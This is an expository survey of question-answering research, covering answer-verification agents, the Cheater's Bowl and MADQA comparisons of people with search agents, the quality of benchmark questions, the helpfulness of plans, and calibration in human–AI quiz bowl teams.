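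Several systems make this kind of checking a separate step. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), a second agent must confirm that the evidence supports a proposed answer and rules out plausible alternatives. For a question about who was president when someone signed a document, for instance, the evidence must cover the date of signing. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes an agent that investigates follow-up questions about an answer. A judge then scores the answer from 1 to 4 and can send the original agent back to try again.

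In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much checking helps. Their system splits a question into separate requirements, searches for evidence on each one, and labels each requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. An answer's score is the share of requirements that are supported. For the "High Hopes" question, the requirements would be that the candidate directed both the film with the song and the film about Grant Matthews. Frank Capra meets both requirements, while Frank Sinatra, who sang the song, meets neither.

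The system tries each question up to four times, stopping early if an answer meets every requirement, and returns the highest-scoring answer. Across four sets of search questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 59.2% to 67.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%.

Much of the gain came from having four attempts. When Zhao and colleagues chose the answer the model was most confident in, GPT-5-mini reached 65.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 75.5%. Asking the model to combine its four answers gave 66.3% and 76.8%. Checking each requirement added about one point over the best alternative for GPT-5-mini and almost nothing for Gemini. Checking helped more when there were more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's score with checking rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while the alternatives levelled off.

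The system also had to treat missing evidence as a reason for doubt. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with four attempts fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, hardly better than with one attempt.

Ordinary chatbots do not always meet that standard. In the answers that Amani and colleagues examined, at least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any page the chatbot cited or retrieved. An automated judge rated ChatGPT's unsupported claims an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them.

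## Judging people and programs on the same questions

Players answered more quiz bowl questions correctly than IRRR did, but IRRR did better on HotpotQA:

| | Players | IRRR |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz bowl | 56.58% | 44.21% |
| HotpotQA | 71.43% | 79.02% |

He and colleagues attribute this reversal to the questions. They think HotpotQA's artificial questions suit simple searches, while quiz bowl writers deliberately separate strong answerers from weak ones. *Quizbowl* (2019), an earlier paper from Boyd-Graber's group, gives this some support by noting that questions that truly need several steps are hard to write. If one search is enough, IRRR has fewer chances to follow a wrong paragraph.

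### Problems with the 2022 comparison

The group had already removed every quiz bowl question that a simpler program could answer, and IRRR was probably good at some of the same questions. If, for example, the filter removed three questions in ten and IRRR could have answered eight in ten of those, its score on the full set would have been about 55%. Players' scores would have risen too, though perhaps by less. The group describes the filter in terms of clues, which HotpotQA questions don't have, so it may have applied only to quiz bowl. If so, it could explain part of the reversal.

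IRRR, like GoldEn Retriever, was also more at home with HotpotQA, because its developers had trained it on questions from that collection.

The players' scores probably leave out some of the questions they found hardest, because players could skip a question and the researchers dropped blank answers. Players could also submit IRRR's answer as their own, and "Cheater's Bowl" does not report how often they did. They cannot always have done so on HotpotQA, since a player who always submitted IRRR's answer would have scored about 79%.

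IRRR's lead on HotpotQA is also less certain than the players' lead on quiz bowl, because players gave only 315 answers to HotpotQA questions. If IRRR answered the same number of questions, a rough 95% interval for its lead runs from 1 to 14 points.

### Questions that separate answerers

The idea that quiz bowl is a better test goes back further in the group's work. In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2020) compare a test for question-answering programs to a trivia tournament. Both are meant to show who is better, and a question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong doesn't help do that. The most useful questions are ones an answerer has roughly an even chance of getting right.

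In a simulation, the two researchers needed 2,500 questions to tell two programs apart with 95% confidence when every question was useful. When three quarters of the questions were too easy or too hard, or had wrong reference answers, the researchers needed 15,000.

By this standard, the quiz bowl questions in Cheater's Bowl look better than the HotpotQA ones, because both scores are closer to 50%. But a set of half trivial and half impossible questions would also average 50%, without distinguishing stronger players from weaker ones. A full quiz bowl question avoids this problem because better players can answer sooner. The accuracy figures above don't reflect that advantage, since an answer after two clues counts the same as an answer after one.

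Boyd-Graber and Börschinger also warn that deleting easy questions can leave a biased sample. The filter in Cheater's Bowl carried this risk and made the question set less fair for comparing people with programs.

Their other complaints are about scoring. One question in a widely used collection asks when the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the accepted answers are 1960 and 1980, which leaves out the women's team's wins in 1998 and 2018. A program that answers with either of those years loses the point and can't protest as a trivia player could.

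Such errors can decide a ranking. The two researchers took two versions of a program that scored 94 and 98 on SQuAD and checked 100 questions on which the newer version had beaten the older one. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially the same. In another seven the reference answers left out a correct alternative, and five questions were bad, so only about a third of the newer version's wins were real.

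They also want researchers to compare programs with people who are good at the task. They note that a program that beats the average person at brain surgery is not necessarily a superhuman surgeon. Cheater's Bowl made such a comparison by recruiting trivia players.

One objection is that trivia is artificial, because the question's writer already knows the answer. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger reply that the same is true of a final exam. This is a fair defence of trivia as a test of skill, but a program that wins at trivia may still do badly on the vague questions that people type into search engines.

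### Suggestions that look helpful

A program can also be judged by how much it helps people, which accuracy does not measure. In the Cheater's Bowl survey, most respondents found the programs' suggested queries sensible, and most agreed that the queries could find relevant passages, but they doubted that the suggestions improved their searches. Players took only 7% of their queries from these suggestions (4% from IRRR and 3% from GoldEn Retriever), according to He and colleagues.

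One player found the suggestions mostly unhelpful unless they were a single person's name. That fits the players' own habit of searching for names.

However, the survey recorded only opinions. To find out whether the suggestions helped, the researchers would have had to hide them from some players and compare the scores.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), Balepur, Shu and colleagues, with Boyd-Graber as senior author, directly tested this gap between what people think helps them and what does. They had language models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 questions, some on maths and some multi-hop trivia. For each question, a user first picked the plan that looked more helpful, then received one of the two at random. Users had three minutes and a calculator or a web search. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

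A simple average would confuse a good plan with a skilled user, so Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how strongly the result depends on skill. The full model also includes the time users took on correct answers. When two plans are for the same question, the plan with the lower β helped more.

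The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time. The team also tried to identify the more helpful plan using reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer, and the results of a GPT-4o agent that followed the same plans. None of these methods was right more than 63% of the time.

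These figures may somewhat understate how well people judge plans. Users carried out each plan only about seven times on average, so the researchers must sometimes have mislabelled which plan was more helpful, and such errors pull agreement towards 50%. But users were also about as fast and accurate with the plan they had picked as with the one they had rejected, and this result does not depend on the labels.

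One trivia question asked which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Users preferred a plan that looked for the country in a single search. Its flaw was hard to see without running the search, which returned an irrelevant page when one user tried it. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

Users tended to prefer shorter plans, and for trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. The Cheater's Bowl players may have judged the programs' long queries the same way. The players' doubts about those queries were reasonable, but the survey cannot show whether they were right.

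### One search tool for people and agents

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the PDF study described earlier, makes a cleaner comparison than the 2022 scores because people and agents used the same BM25 search to answer the same 500 test questions, which come from a new set called MADQA. People and the best agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. People who received the right pages instead of searching for them scored 99.4%.

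The researchers conclude that people and Gemini succeeded on different questions. Their evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value was 0.24 for people and Gemini, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

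People and Gemini were both right or both wrong on 393 of the 500 questions (79%). Kappa is still low because both were usually right, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 71% of questions. They mostly succeeded on the same questions but often failed on different ones. Of the 86 questions that people failed on, Gemini failed on only 33.

When only people failed, they had usually found the right page and misread it. One person, asked which trousers a dress code banned, listed the ones it allowed. When Gemini failed, it had missed the right document as often as it had misread it.

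After their first query, people had answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Gemini about 12%. Gemini's first query found the right document nearly as often as people's did, so most of this gap must come from what happened after the search. People could open a document and page through it without searching again, while Gemini saw only the five best-matching pages and needed another search to see more.

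Prior knowledge may have helped both the people and the models. Employees of a data company wrote the questions, but the researchers do not report whether the people they tested had helped write them or had seen the documents before. The documents are public, so they may also have been in the models' training data. When six models had to guess without any documents, they got 9% to 15% of the answers right.

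The choice of questions matters here, as it did in Cheater's Bowl. The researchers reserved a fifth of the test for questions that at most one of 16 models had solved, which probably favoured people. For the rest, they preferred questions that strong models got right and weak ones got wrong, which may have favoured Gemini. The result is also for a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

The researchers also measured how accuracy changed with effort. They sorted the questions from fewest search steps to most and kept a running total:

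D_k = sum over the first k questions of (y − ȳ)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of D minus the lowest. If five of ten questions were answered correctly, and those five had the shortest searches, D would climb to 2.5 and fall back to 0, giving a Kuiper statistic of 2.5. If the right and wrong answers alternated instead, the statistic would be 0.5.

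People scored 14.6, Gemini 25.8, and an agent running on GPT-5 Mini 73.2. Chance alone would give about 11 for 500 questions at 82% accuracy, so people's accuracy hardly depended on how many steps they took. The agents' longer searches failed more often. However, a low score does not prove good judgement, since someone who made every search the same length would also get one. People were also less accurate on questions that took them longer, getting 86% right when they took less than a minute and 68% when they took more than ten.

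### Answering together

On MADQA, either people or Gemini had the right answer to 467 of the 500 questions (93%). A team could approach that score only if it knew whose answer to trust.

*GRACE* (2025), led by Yoo Yeon Sung of Boyd-Graber's group, tested programs' calibration, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Quiz bowl suits this test because players must decide after each clue whether they are sure enough to buzz. The six language models in the study were often worse calibrated than well-informed people. They had trouble with abstract descriptions, made far-fetched guesses, and gave confident wrong answers after only a few clues.

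Carroll explains why calibration can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a person and a program both wrongly answer "Persepolis" to a question about an ancient capital, the person with 25% confidence and the program with 75%. They score the same on accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, squares the gap between confidence and outcome, so the person's penalty is 0.06 and the program's is 0.56. *GRACE* uses its own measure, CalScore, which takes human calibration as its reference. According to Carroll, the programs answered more questions correctly, but people scored better when the scoring included confidence.

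The group then studied what people do with such a teammate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people and programs played quiz bowl on the same team. Any of them could buzz on the opening question, and a team could mute a program that kept buzzing with wrong answers. One team muted a program immediately after an egregious mistake. A muted program still offered suggestions in the bonus round, so a team could use its knowledge without trusting it to decide when to buzz.

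In the bonus round, people first answered without help. They then saw suggestions from two programs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided together on an answer. This order fixes a weakness of Cheater's Bowl, which showed the programs' suggestions from the start. Recording the first answer lets researchers see whether a suggestion changed people's minds and whether the change improved their answer.

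People sometimes kept a wrong answer when the program had the right one, because its explanation was poor. At other times they gave up the right answer for the program's wrong one, which Boyd-Graber told Carroll was the worst case. He and his colleagues concluded that people trusted themselves too little.

That tendency might seem reasonable, since programs now answer more questions correctly than people do. In 2019, four *Jeopardy!* champions beat QANTA by 190 points to 160. The program was as quick and accurate as they were on plain facts, but it sometimes failed on clues that needed lateral thinking. In May 2026, Boyd-Graber told Carroll that computers are now more accurate than even good players. On a recent set of quiz bowl questions, the program answered 70% correctly and people about 55%.

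The 55% is close to the players' score in Cheater's Bowl, but the questions and conditions differed, so the two figures do not show that people's performance has stayed the same. The size of the program's lead also depends on the questions. Boyd-Graber often asks his students to write questions that exploit AI's weaknesses, such as one about a book published last week. Computers are catching up on such questions, and a search agent could look up the book.
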